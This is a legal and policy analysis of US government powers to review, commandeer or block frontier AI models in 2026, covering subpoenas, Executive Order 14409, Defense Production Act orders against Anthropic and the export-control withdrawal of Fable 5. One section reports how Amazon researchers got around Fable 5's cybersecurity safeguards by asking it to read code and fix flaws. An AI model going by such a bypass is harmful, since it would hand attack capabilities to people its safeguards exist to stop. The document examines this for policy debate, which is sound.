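The objection about supply is more serious. BIS answered in 2024 that defense contractors were building AI into their products, so the government had to know how many firms could make advanced models and whether those models were reliable and safe from sabotage. This reasoning covers computing capacity, security measures and most test results on cyberattacks or weapons. Applying it to a model's effects on teenagers or elections would be a stretch. A judge would decide where the limit lies, though the words "in his discretion"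 give the president latitude within it. The major questions doctrine would probably not help the company much, since a reporting duty for 15 firms forbids nothing and costs them little. A court would therefore probably uphold a demand for safety-test results if the government gave a credible defense reason.

Section 705 lets officials obtain information about a model, but it does not expressly let them order a new test, delay a release or make the company fix a fault. A government lawyer could argue that the power to inspect "property" covers the model itself, so federal experts may test it themselves. No court has ruled on that reading, and Congress was thinking of factories and ledgers when it passed the law in 1950.

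### Executive Order 14409

By 2026, some companies were submitting models voluntarily. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, had carried out more than 40 evaluations since 2024 under agreements with two developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. The Next Web pointed out that these agreements are weak because a company that finds a dangerous capability in its model can legally decline to submit it.

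Trump then considered an order on the subject but canceled the signing planned for May 21. According to PBS, he told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that the unsigned draft had a 90-day review period. On June 2, Trump signed a version with a 30-day period.

Section 3 of that order, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), creates a category called "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early, so the public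 may have to wait longer than 30 days.

The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the legal basis for a license, but this gives companies only limited protection because section 5 preserves every power agencies hold under other laws, including export controls. Section 5 also denies companies any right to enforce the order in court.

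Officials finished the framework for these reviews by August 3 and went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House the next day. The companies there agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the developer must reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access and limit its own employees' use of it. The limit on employee use could hinder developers the most, because they use unreleased models in their own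 research.

The White House decided not to publish the framework. Defending the decision, an official told Axios that information being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a concern that companies that weren't included may not volunteer for a process they know so little about. Smaller developers also worry that customers will prefer models that look government-approved. The text was still secret on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

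In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interpreted this as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

The government had asked for more than early access to a model before it finished the framework. In June 2026, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

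OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on June 24 that this was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible, according to The Information. The first group had 20 partners, and Altman wrote in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", as Quartz (2026) reported. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). The government then lifted the restrictions, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, thirteen days after announcing the limited preview.

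OpenAI said in a statement quoted by DW that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It also objected that such a process keeps the best tools from people who could use them. In his memo, Altman called the arrangement "not our preferred long-term model" and promised to work with the government on something more sustainable.

### When a voluntary review becomes coercive

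A review is voluntary if a company can refuse it, or release its model when the review period ends, without being punished by the government. OpenAI had reason to doubt that it could, because earlier in June the government had used an export-control order to force its rival Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. OpenAI also had no fixed end date, since the 30-day limit was for a framework that did not yet exist, so its wide release depended on satisfying officials.

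Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a system of soft compliance. She thinks a developer cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk (Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) raised the possibility that officials could use the timing of a review to extract concessions on other matters. Keeping the threshold secret makes this easier, because a company cannot show that its model falls below a threshold it does not know.

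The government replies that it is cooperating with companies, not licensing them. A White House spokeswoman described Executive Order 14409 as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Trump had rejected an earlier draft because he feared it would slow companies down, and the one he signed expressly disclaims licensing. Officials can also point out that models that find software flaws could help foreign militaries and intelligence services as well as the people repairing them, and that testing a model after its release is too late to prevent the first attacks. OpenAI had its wide release within two weeks. Not every company wants less government involvement. Gao reports that Anthropic favors mandatory testing and would let the government block high-risk models.

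This is a good defense of asking for early access. It is less convincing for GPT-5.6, where officials chose OpenAI's customers one at a time without statutory authority. OpenAI would still have had trouble suing, because it had agreed to the request and the government had issued no order for a judge to review. A company could use the law on informal threats, but it would need evidence that an official had linked refusal to a penalty. The Anthropic order made the threat credible even if no one mentioned it, and a judge may not treat an unspoken threat as coercion.

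A company that gives in also makes it harder for the next one to resist. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source saying the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". If most large developers submit their models, one that refuses will stand out to officials and cautious customers.

### Getting a test result from an unwilling company

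If a company declines the voluntary review, an official who wants its safety-test results has to use section 705. If CAISI has already tested the model, the official must first check whether CAISI's data would be enough. The demand should go to only one or a few companies, because sending the same questions to ten or more normally triggers the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can add months of public notice and White House review.

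Section 705 sets no minimum response time, and under Commerce's survey rules the deadline is the one stated in the letter the company receives. The preparation and court times in this table are estimates.

| Step | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Define the scope and purpose, and check other agencies' data | Commerce | 3 to 10 days |
| Send a subpoena for named test results and wait for the answer | Commerce, then the company | 30 days, the period in the 2024 proposal |
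| Ask a district court to enforce the subpoena, and obtain an order | Justice Department, then a judge | 3 to 8 weeks |

A company that obeys the subpoena would therefore hand over its results in 33 to 40 days, and one that challenges it in court and loses would do so in about 55 to 95 days. An official could set a deadline of one week, though a judge might think that unreasonable for a large request. An appeal could add months if the company won a stay. By then the model would probably be on sale, because a subpoena does not stop a release.

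## Ordering a company to supply its models

To get the use of a company's model, the US government can turn to Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other work and decide who gets scarce goods and services. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the DPA on February 24, 2026, probably meaning Title I. He never issued an order under that title, so no court has ruled on how it applies to AI models.

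### Whether Title I is in force

Title I was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on December 11. Congress gave most of the DPA an expiry date and has renewed the law at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

The latest renewals have been short. The law lapsed on September 30, 2025, leaving the power to put priority ratings on contracts "in limbo" for about six weeks, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts. Congress revived the law that November. In December the annual defense act extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The December 11 date comes from one sentence in a stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2, reproduced in the Congressional Record (2026).

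Another extension looked likely but not certain. Government funding runs out on the same day, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on November 30 that lawmakers expected to pass a new stopgap funding law lasting until February or March. They could extend the DPA in that law, as they did in September.

Four sections of the DPA never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). They bar wage and price controls that Congress has not approved, shield companies from liability for obeying DPA orders, allow voluntary agreements between industry and government, and authorize the review of foreign investment. If Title I lapsed again, officials could not issue new compulsory orders until Congress revived it.

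The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688), a U.S. House bill, would renew the Defense Production Act for five years. It would let the president use Title I only in a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order from $10,000 to $100,000.

These limits are weaker than they look. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats the emergency requirement as a condition on any use of Title I. But the bill puts that requirement in a subsection about controlling the general distribution of materials in the civilian market, so government lawyers could argue that an ordinary order to one company needs no emergency. A president can also declare a national emergency with a signature. Another clause would let agencies waive their own rules to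 speed up purchases of "critical technologies". If AI models count as critical technologies, officials could waive the rules that now allow a company to refuse.

A House committee approved H.R. 7688 by a vote of 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. In June, the bill's sponsor, Warren Davidson, offered its text as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Congress had still not finished the defense bill on November 30, according to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026). H.R. 7688 will expire if Congress does not pass it, alone or inside another bill, before the session ends in early January 2027.

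Some news about the DPA concerns Title III, which lets the government subsidize production. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that has paid for a gas pipeline and power lines. The companies that receive this money want it, whereas officials can use Title I on a company that refuses.

### Priority orders

The first power in Title I lets the president require that contracts he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over any other contract. To secure that priority, he can require any person he finds capable of the work to accept an order. The statute excludes contracts of employment, so an order binds the company but does not stop its engineers from resigning.

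A 2012 executive order divides this power among several departments. Commerce covers everything not assigned to another department, which would include AI services. It runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System and lets the Pentagon place rated orders under it. The Pentagon does this routinely, placing roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, mostly with willing contractors.

A rated order goes through these steps:

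1. The Pentagon, the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security determines that a program promotes the national defense.
2. The buyer sends an order with a priority rating, a specific delivery date, a signature, and a statement that the company must follow the DPA rules. Most orders carry a "DO" rating. A "DX" rating, for the most urgent programs, outranks it.
3. The company accepts or rejects the order in writing. It has at most 15 working days for a DO order and less for a DX order. In an emergency, the buyer can demand an answer within hours.
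4. If the company accepts, it reschedules other work as needed to meet the delivery date. It also passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so an order to an AI company could move its cloud provider's other customers back in the queue.
5. If the two sides disagree, either can ask Commerce to step in, and Commerce can direct the company to accept.

The company cannot charge the government more than it charges comparable customers, and it cannot refuse because it would rather serve someone else. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. Otherwise, three of the permitted grounds for rejection matter to an AI company:

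- The buyer will not meet the seller's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. This would cover an unreleased model that only the company's own researchers use.

All three apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". A company that relies on one of them has a good initial defense, but Commerce can overrule it. The company would then have to argue that the statute itself does not allow the order.

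Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order risks the same maximum fine and prison term as someone who defies a section 705 demand. The government can also ask a federal judge to order compliance.

A company that obeys an order is not liable for damages for any act that results "directly or indirectly" from compliance, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976, a federal appeals court applied this protection to McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late during the Vietnam War because it put military work first, partly at the government's informal request. But the protection does not require the government to cover the company's losses. The Supreme Court ruled this in 1996, when makers of Agent Orange wanted the government to reimburse their settlements with veterans who blamed the chemical for their illnesses.

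### Allocation

The second power lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and he chooses the method, amount and conditions. An allocation order can require a company to reserve capacity for future defense orders, require it to take or avoid a specific action, or cap how much of a material, service or facility anyone may use for a given purpose.

Congress barred the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. He must also find that the government could not otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Under the 2012 order, a department can prepare these findings but the president must approve them.

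Commerce's rules further limit allocation to cases where priority orders would not produce enough supply or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. Officials must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers, without making any of them give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. An allocation order aimed at a single AI company would be hard to reconcile with these rules, though Commerce could try to rewrite them.

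During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide steel, copper and aluminum between military and civilian factories. The original DPA also allowed the president to requisition property and set prices and wages, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953.

Officials have seldom used allocation since. LawAI's survey found no use of it after the Cold War. But *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) counts as allocation the pandemic measures that kept medical supplies in the country. In April 2020, for example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted exports of masks and gloves.

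The Trump and Biden administrations made more use of priority ratings during the pandemic, especially to move vaccine makers to the front of their suppliers' queues. Trump went further in March 2020, when he directed officials to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which the company did not normally make. General Motors was already working with a ventilator company on a plan to build them. The order shows that officials think they can require a company to make a new product, but General Motors did not challenge it, so no court ruled on whether they can.

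### More capacity on existing terms

A government can most easily defend a demand for more of what a company already sells. For example, an agency might demand that its queries be answered first, at the usual price and under the usual usage policy. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls this use of the Defense Production Act (DPA) well established and notes that the government already uses it for software and IT services.

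A company would have to base its objection on the quantity ordered. If an agency takes so much capacity that ordinary customers lose service, the company could argue that the government is controlling the civilian market without making the required findings. The government would reply that it is buying for itself, and that rated orders for aircraft and electronics have for decades delayed deliveries to civilian customers. The government would probably win unless the order took most of what the company could supply.

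### The same model without contractual limits

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon mainly wanted the existing Claude model without the two contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The government's best argument is that Claude would be the same product, with the same weights and abilities, under different contract terms. Anthropic could object that the Pentagon refuses its regular terms of sale. Government lawyers would answer that Anthropic had already relaxed many of its terms for the Pentagon, which suggests that they were negotiable. Commerce could also overrule the objection, or officials could switch to the allocation power, which contains the broad phrase "upon such conditions". Rozenshtein thinks this language arguably favors the government, though he quotes Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, as saying that neither side has "a slam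 dunk".

Anthropic would reply that the limits are part of the service it sells. It has been flexible about other limits but has never sold Claude to anyone without these two, so they are regular terms of sale. Congress also let the president force a company to accept an order "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests that the president can move a buyer up the queue but not rewrite the contract. The conditions in the allocation clause may also cover only who receives a scarce service and how much they receive.

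Another weakness of the allocation route is that officials would have trouble claiming they could not get an unrestricted model elsewhere. By late February, other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had agreed for classified work too. Officials would have to show that Claude was better than its rivals at something the military needed, which was plausible at the time but may not stay true for long.

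The two clauses give Anthropic little beyond a right to complain or sue, so a judge weighing hardships might be reluctant to block an order that removed them. But their limited effect also weakens the government's claim of urgent need, because they do not physically stop soldiers from doing anything.

An order that named one version of Claude would also go out of date quickly, since Hegseth wants each new model soon after its release, and the Pentagon would need another order for the next version. If the order covered all future versions, Anthropic could object to having to supply products that did not yet exist.

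I think the government and the company would have about equal chances in court over this demand. The statute's wording favors the government, but Commerce's existing rules and the lack of any precedent favor the company.

### A model retrained without its safeguards

Even without contractual limits, a model may refuse some requests because of how its developer trained it. The government could order the developer to train those refusals out.

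Government lawyers would begin with the DPA's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. They would add that agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security have long believed they can order products a company does not ordinarily make, citing the General Motors ventilators. Their best fact might be that Anthropic has already made versions of Claude for national security agencies, so adapting a model to the government's needs looks like a service it performs.

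The company would argue that a retrained model is a new product because it has different weights, needs new safety tests, and has never been offered to anyone. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who argues that if Congress had meant to let officials order products a company does not supply, it should have said so clearly. The major questions doctrine also supports this argument.

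The answer may depend on how much work the order requires. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means giving it a small amount of extra training for a particular task. A company that sells this service would struggle to refuse a rated order for it, at least if it lets other customers train for the same task. Removing safeguards that the company keeps in every version is much harder to describe as an existing service, and a court would probably treat the result as a new product.

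The closest precedent is from 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would help unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets judges issue orders to support their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". In a second case, in California, the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped its request, so no appeals court settled the question. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, in which Congress did authorize some compulsion. But a judge could still hesitate to make a company build something that undermines the design of its own product.

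Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining is compelled speech. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites that expressed a message she rejected. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks on moral grounds can argue that an order to reverse the training forces it to express the opposite view. The Court also recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some of social media companies' choices about which posts to display are protected expression.

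The government would argue that it is ordering a tool, because software that picks out a vehicle in a drone video expresses nobody's opinion, and an analyst using it on a classified network would not think Anthropic was speaking. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court upheld a law that pressed law schools to admit military recruiters, because hosting the recruiters did not mean agreeing with them. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether the First Amendment protects decisions a company has handed over to an AI.

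Her doubt applies better to a model's individual answers than to its training, because people decide what to train a model to refuse. The speech claim is therefore serious when the safeguards reflect the company's values, but weaker when they only prevent technical errors. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he considered the models unreliable, which is an engineering judgment. A judge might avoid the speech question by ruling that the DPA does not authorize forced retraining.

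### The threat of February 24

Hegseth did not say publicly which of these demands he would make under the DPA. The uncertainty may have helped him, since Anthropic had to consider the worst of them. Baker wrote that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result without invoking the law.

Anthropic refused on February 26 despite the threat of a Defense Production Act (DPA) order. The next day, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk instead. A DPA order would have kept Claude in military use on the Pentagon's terms, while the designation was meant to remove it.

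Rozenshtein pointed out before the deadline that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implies that the technology is essential to national defense and the other that its supplier is a danger. The government could answer that both can be true. If the military depends on a tool that its vendor might withdraw, officials have a reason to secure the supply now and replace the vendor later. That answer would be more convincing if officials had ordered continued supply while they looked for a replacement.

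### A hypothetical order for a fifth of capacity

Suppose Congress extends Title I and the Pentagon orders a fifth of the computing capacity a company uses to serve its models. The order lasts a year, at the usual price and terms. The company has no spare capacity, so it would have to cut service to its other customers by 20 percent. If its capacity grew by 5 percent a month, it would need almost four months to restore their service.

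The Pentagon would first have to find the money, because the DPA gives its orders priority but does not fund them. If the company earned $40 billion a year from serving its models, a fifth of its capacity would cost about $8 billion, or 40 times the ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 contract. The stopgap law also bars the Pentagon from starting projects that had no funding in the previous fiscal year, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* explains.

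If the money is available, the dispute might run as follows. The delivery date is part of the example, and the other dates are estimates.

| Day | Government | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Pentagon sends a DO-rated order for delivery on day 30 | Lawyers and engineers begin to review it |
| 5 | The Pentagon asks Commerce for help | Rejects the order in writing, arguing that it controls the civilian market without the required findings |
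| 8 | Commerce directs the company to accept | Prepares to sue |
| 9 | The Justice Department asks a judge to enforce the order | Sues and asks for a temporary restraining order |
| 12 to 14 | Argues that delay would harm military operations | Argues that it would lose customers for good; the judge makes a first ruling |
| 30 | Delivery is due | Must begin supplying unless a judge has halted the order |
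| 30 to 45 | Appeals if it loses | The judge rules on a preliminary injunction; the company appeals if it loses |
| 45 to 75 | Asks for a stay if the company won | Asks for emergency relief if the government won |

The company would probably lose the first ruling. The order covers an existing service on existing terms, and the government pays for it. The company can show that departing customers may never return, but a judge would weigh this against officers' testimony about military needs. The DPA's wording also requires judges to grant an injunction when the government shows a violation, but the Supreme Court held in 1944 that similar wording in a wartime price-control law left judges some discretion. The company could therefore still ask for a smaller order or a later delivery date.

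Refusing outright is therefore a poor strategy. From day 8, once Commerce has rejected the company's reason for refusing, the company's executives could be prosecuted if it still refuses, and the government might look for a legal basis to seize the capacity. Rozenshtein expects the company to comply under protest and immediately ask for a restraining order. Complying shields it from liability to customers whose service it cuts, and it can still ask the judge to declare the order unlawful.

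If the same order also removed the usage limits, the company could reject it because the Pentagon would not accept its regular terms, and would have a much better chance of getting a restraining order in the second week. An official who mainly needs computing capacity would do well to leave the usage policy out of the order.

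## Stopping a release with export controls

Having a model's test results or a contract to use it does not give officials the power to keep it from the public. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls instead. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models for every customer worldwide, including Americans, although the law he cited covers only exports and foreign persons.

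### Items, exports and releases

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs exports of civilian products and knowledge that could also serve a foreign military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Unlike the Defense Production Act, the 2018 act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

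The scope of the power depends on a few definitions, most of them in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter:

- An **item** is a commodity, software or technology.
- **Technology** includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item".
- An **export** is the sending of an item out of the United States in any manner. It is also the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which the regulations call a deemed export.
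- A **release** happens, under the regulations, when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in speech or writing.
- A **foreign person** is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Companies organized abroad count too.

If a chip design company in California shows a controlled blueprint to an Indian engineer on a work visa, US export rules treat this as an export to India.

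BIS usually imposes controls by issuing a rule that binds everyone who exports the listed item. It can act quickly because Congress exempted export controls from the usual requirement to invite public comment. But it must notify two congressional committees before it amends the regulations, and the rule is public.

An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it and can take effect on delivery. The government does not publish it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce has used the letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking tools to particular Chinese buyers, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic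 "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). In August 2022, for example, Nvidia and AMD received letters about their advanced chips roughly six weeks before the general controls came out.

A company that ignores a letter risks much more than one that defies a DPA order. A willful violation can bring a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction and do not require proof of intent. Commerce can also bar a violator from exporting anything.

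### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release. On June 9, it launched Fable 5, a public version with safeguards meant to block cybersecurity tasks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

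Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around the safeguards. The government learned of their report and asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, according to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser cited in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter required the company to get a license before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (published by Bloomberg and reprinted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply, though five U.S. senators (2026) later wrote that the order took effect immediately.

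Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. House asked Lutnick for his evidence and legal basis (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

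On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but Fable 5 remained blocked. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He also reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

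On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Fable 5 began to return to customers worldwide the next day. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had clearance for US organizations and that the company would coordinate wider access with the government, according to MLex (2026).

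The order had lasted 18 days. Anthropic got its models back without suing, but it gave the government a commitment about future releases that the government's published rules did not require.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick told Anthropic that the models might reach military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern. His letter did not mention a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), which was the explanation an administration official gave Axios on the day of the order. The official added that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

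These explanations are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could use a jailbroken model to find flaws in American networks, and a short delay would give defenders time to repair them. Officials had also asked for voluntary action before the order. When a congresswoman suggested that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said that CAISI, Commerce's testing office, handled such assessments.

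Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the seriousness of the finding. According to the company, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. This had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Government agencies and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It wanted any power to block models to come from a statute that set a fair and open process.

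Whether withdrawing Fable 5 was justified depends on how much the bypass added to what an attacker could already do. The withdrawal protected little if GPT-5.5 could produce the same results, but a few weeks' delay may have been justified if the technique could be extended to serious flaws. Lutnick's letter contained no technical evaluation that would settle the question.

Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. As written, the order did not stop an American criminal from using Fable 5, but it barred a British hospital from using the model to repair its software. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. A company that verified its customers' nationality or residence could have kept its domestic service running, so export controls would be much less useful for stopping such a company's release at home.

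### Whether using a model is an export

Model weights fit the legal definition of technology better than any other part of an AI system, and Rozenshtein calls them the actual technology item. If a foreign engineer at Anthropic can inspect or copy controlled weights, the company has probably made a deemed export. That part of the order therefore had a reasonable legal basis, though Rozenshtein pointed out that it could lock out the researchers needed to fix the problem.

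Ordinary customers never receive the weights; they send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. Lutnick's order was new in covering the models themselves and any access to them. Lawyers at Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce had never before treated a model as controlled technology apart from its weights or source code. They added that Lutnick had not identified any item whose development, production or use required the models.

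Classifying the model as software would not make a user's access to it an export. A deemed export, which is a release to a foreign person inside the United States, must involve technology or source code. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a chatbot user sees neither the source code nor the weights. If the customer is abroad, the government must show that the software left the country, but the software stayed on the server.

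Commerce's past advice is another difficulty. In advisory opinions on cloud computing from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no software or controlled technology. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. That consistency helps the company under *Loper Bright*.

In January 2026, the House also treated remote access as a gap in the law when it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Companies can argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. But lawmakers sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and judges are wary of inferring much from a bill that only one chamber has approved.

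Government lawyers have two better replies. The first is that access gives away the technology piece by piece through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Officials can point out that Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that engineers can also work backward from object code to source code, yet the regulations do not treat releasing object code as releasing the source. BIS also wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

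The other reply is that the model's answers can themselves be exports. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user information necessary to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer may count as "technology" under the export rules, and Anthropic has clearly sent it abroad. This is the government's strongest argument about remote users. But most answers help people write emails or debug ordinary software. To justify a ban on all of them, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards failed so badly that no narrower restriction would work, which the two sides disputed.

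Anthropic might have argued that its models were exempt as published software. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this plausible, because the regulations exclude software that is widely available to the public. But the argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position that its users never receive the software.

### The two authorities in the letter

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which requires the commerce secretary to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The section expressly permits interim controls, including a notice to one person that a license is required. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

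The text allows a letter to a single company, but only for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Subsection (a) requires a public comment period and an interagency process in which agencies consider whether controls would work and how they would affect American development. Kessler told Congress that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

The government could give two answers, though neither is very strong. It could say that an "interim" control is useful because it comes before the full process is complete, but identifying the technology is a separate condition, even for an interim control. It could also point to 2018, when Commerce asked for public comments on a list of candidate technologies that included AI, but such a general notice could hardly have identified two models released in 2026. The four House members asked Lutnick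 directly about the identification step. They also asked whether he was relying on section 4813(a)(15) of the same Act, which might give the government a fallback.

The secretary also cannot use Section 4817 on exports that the emergency economic powers law exempts, including "informational materials" such as books, films and news reports. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the order, argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. This is more plausible for the answers, which are mostly text, than for Fable 5 itself, a program that can write working attack code.

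The other authority was section 744.22(b) of Title 15, a regulation in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The bureau created the regulation in 2021 and can use it to tell a company that "specific exports" need a license because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in one of the named countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea.

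The definition of a military-intelligence purpose is limited to work on weapons and other military equipment, such as developing, operating or repairing them, in support of a military intelligence service, so ordinary hacking might not qualify. The government would have a stronger case if it relied on the rule about military-intelligence users. The regulation names Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department as such users, and a risk that either would get the model is enough for the controls to apply. The GRU has a long record of cyberattacks, so a judge would probably accept that it wanted a tool like Mythos 5.

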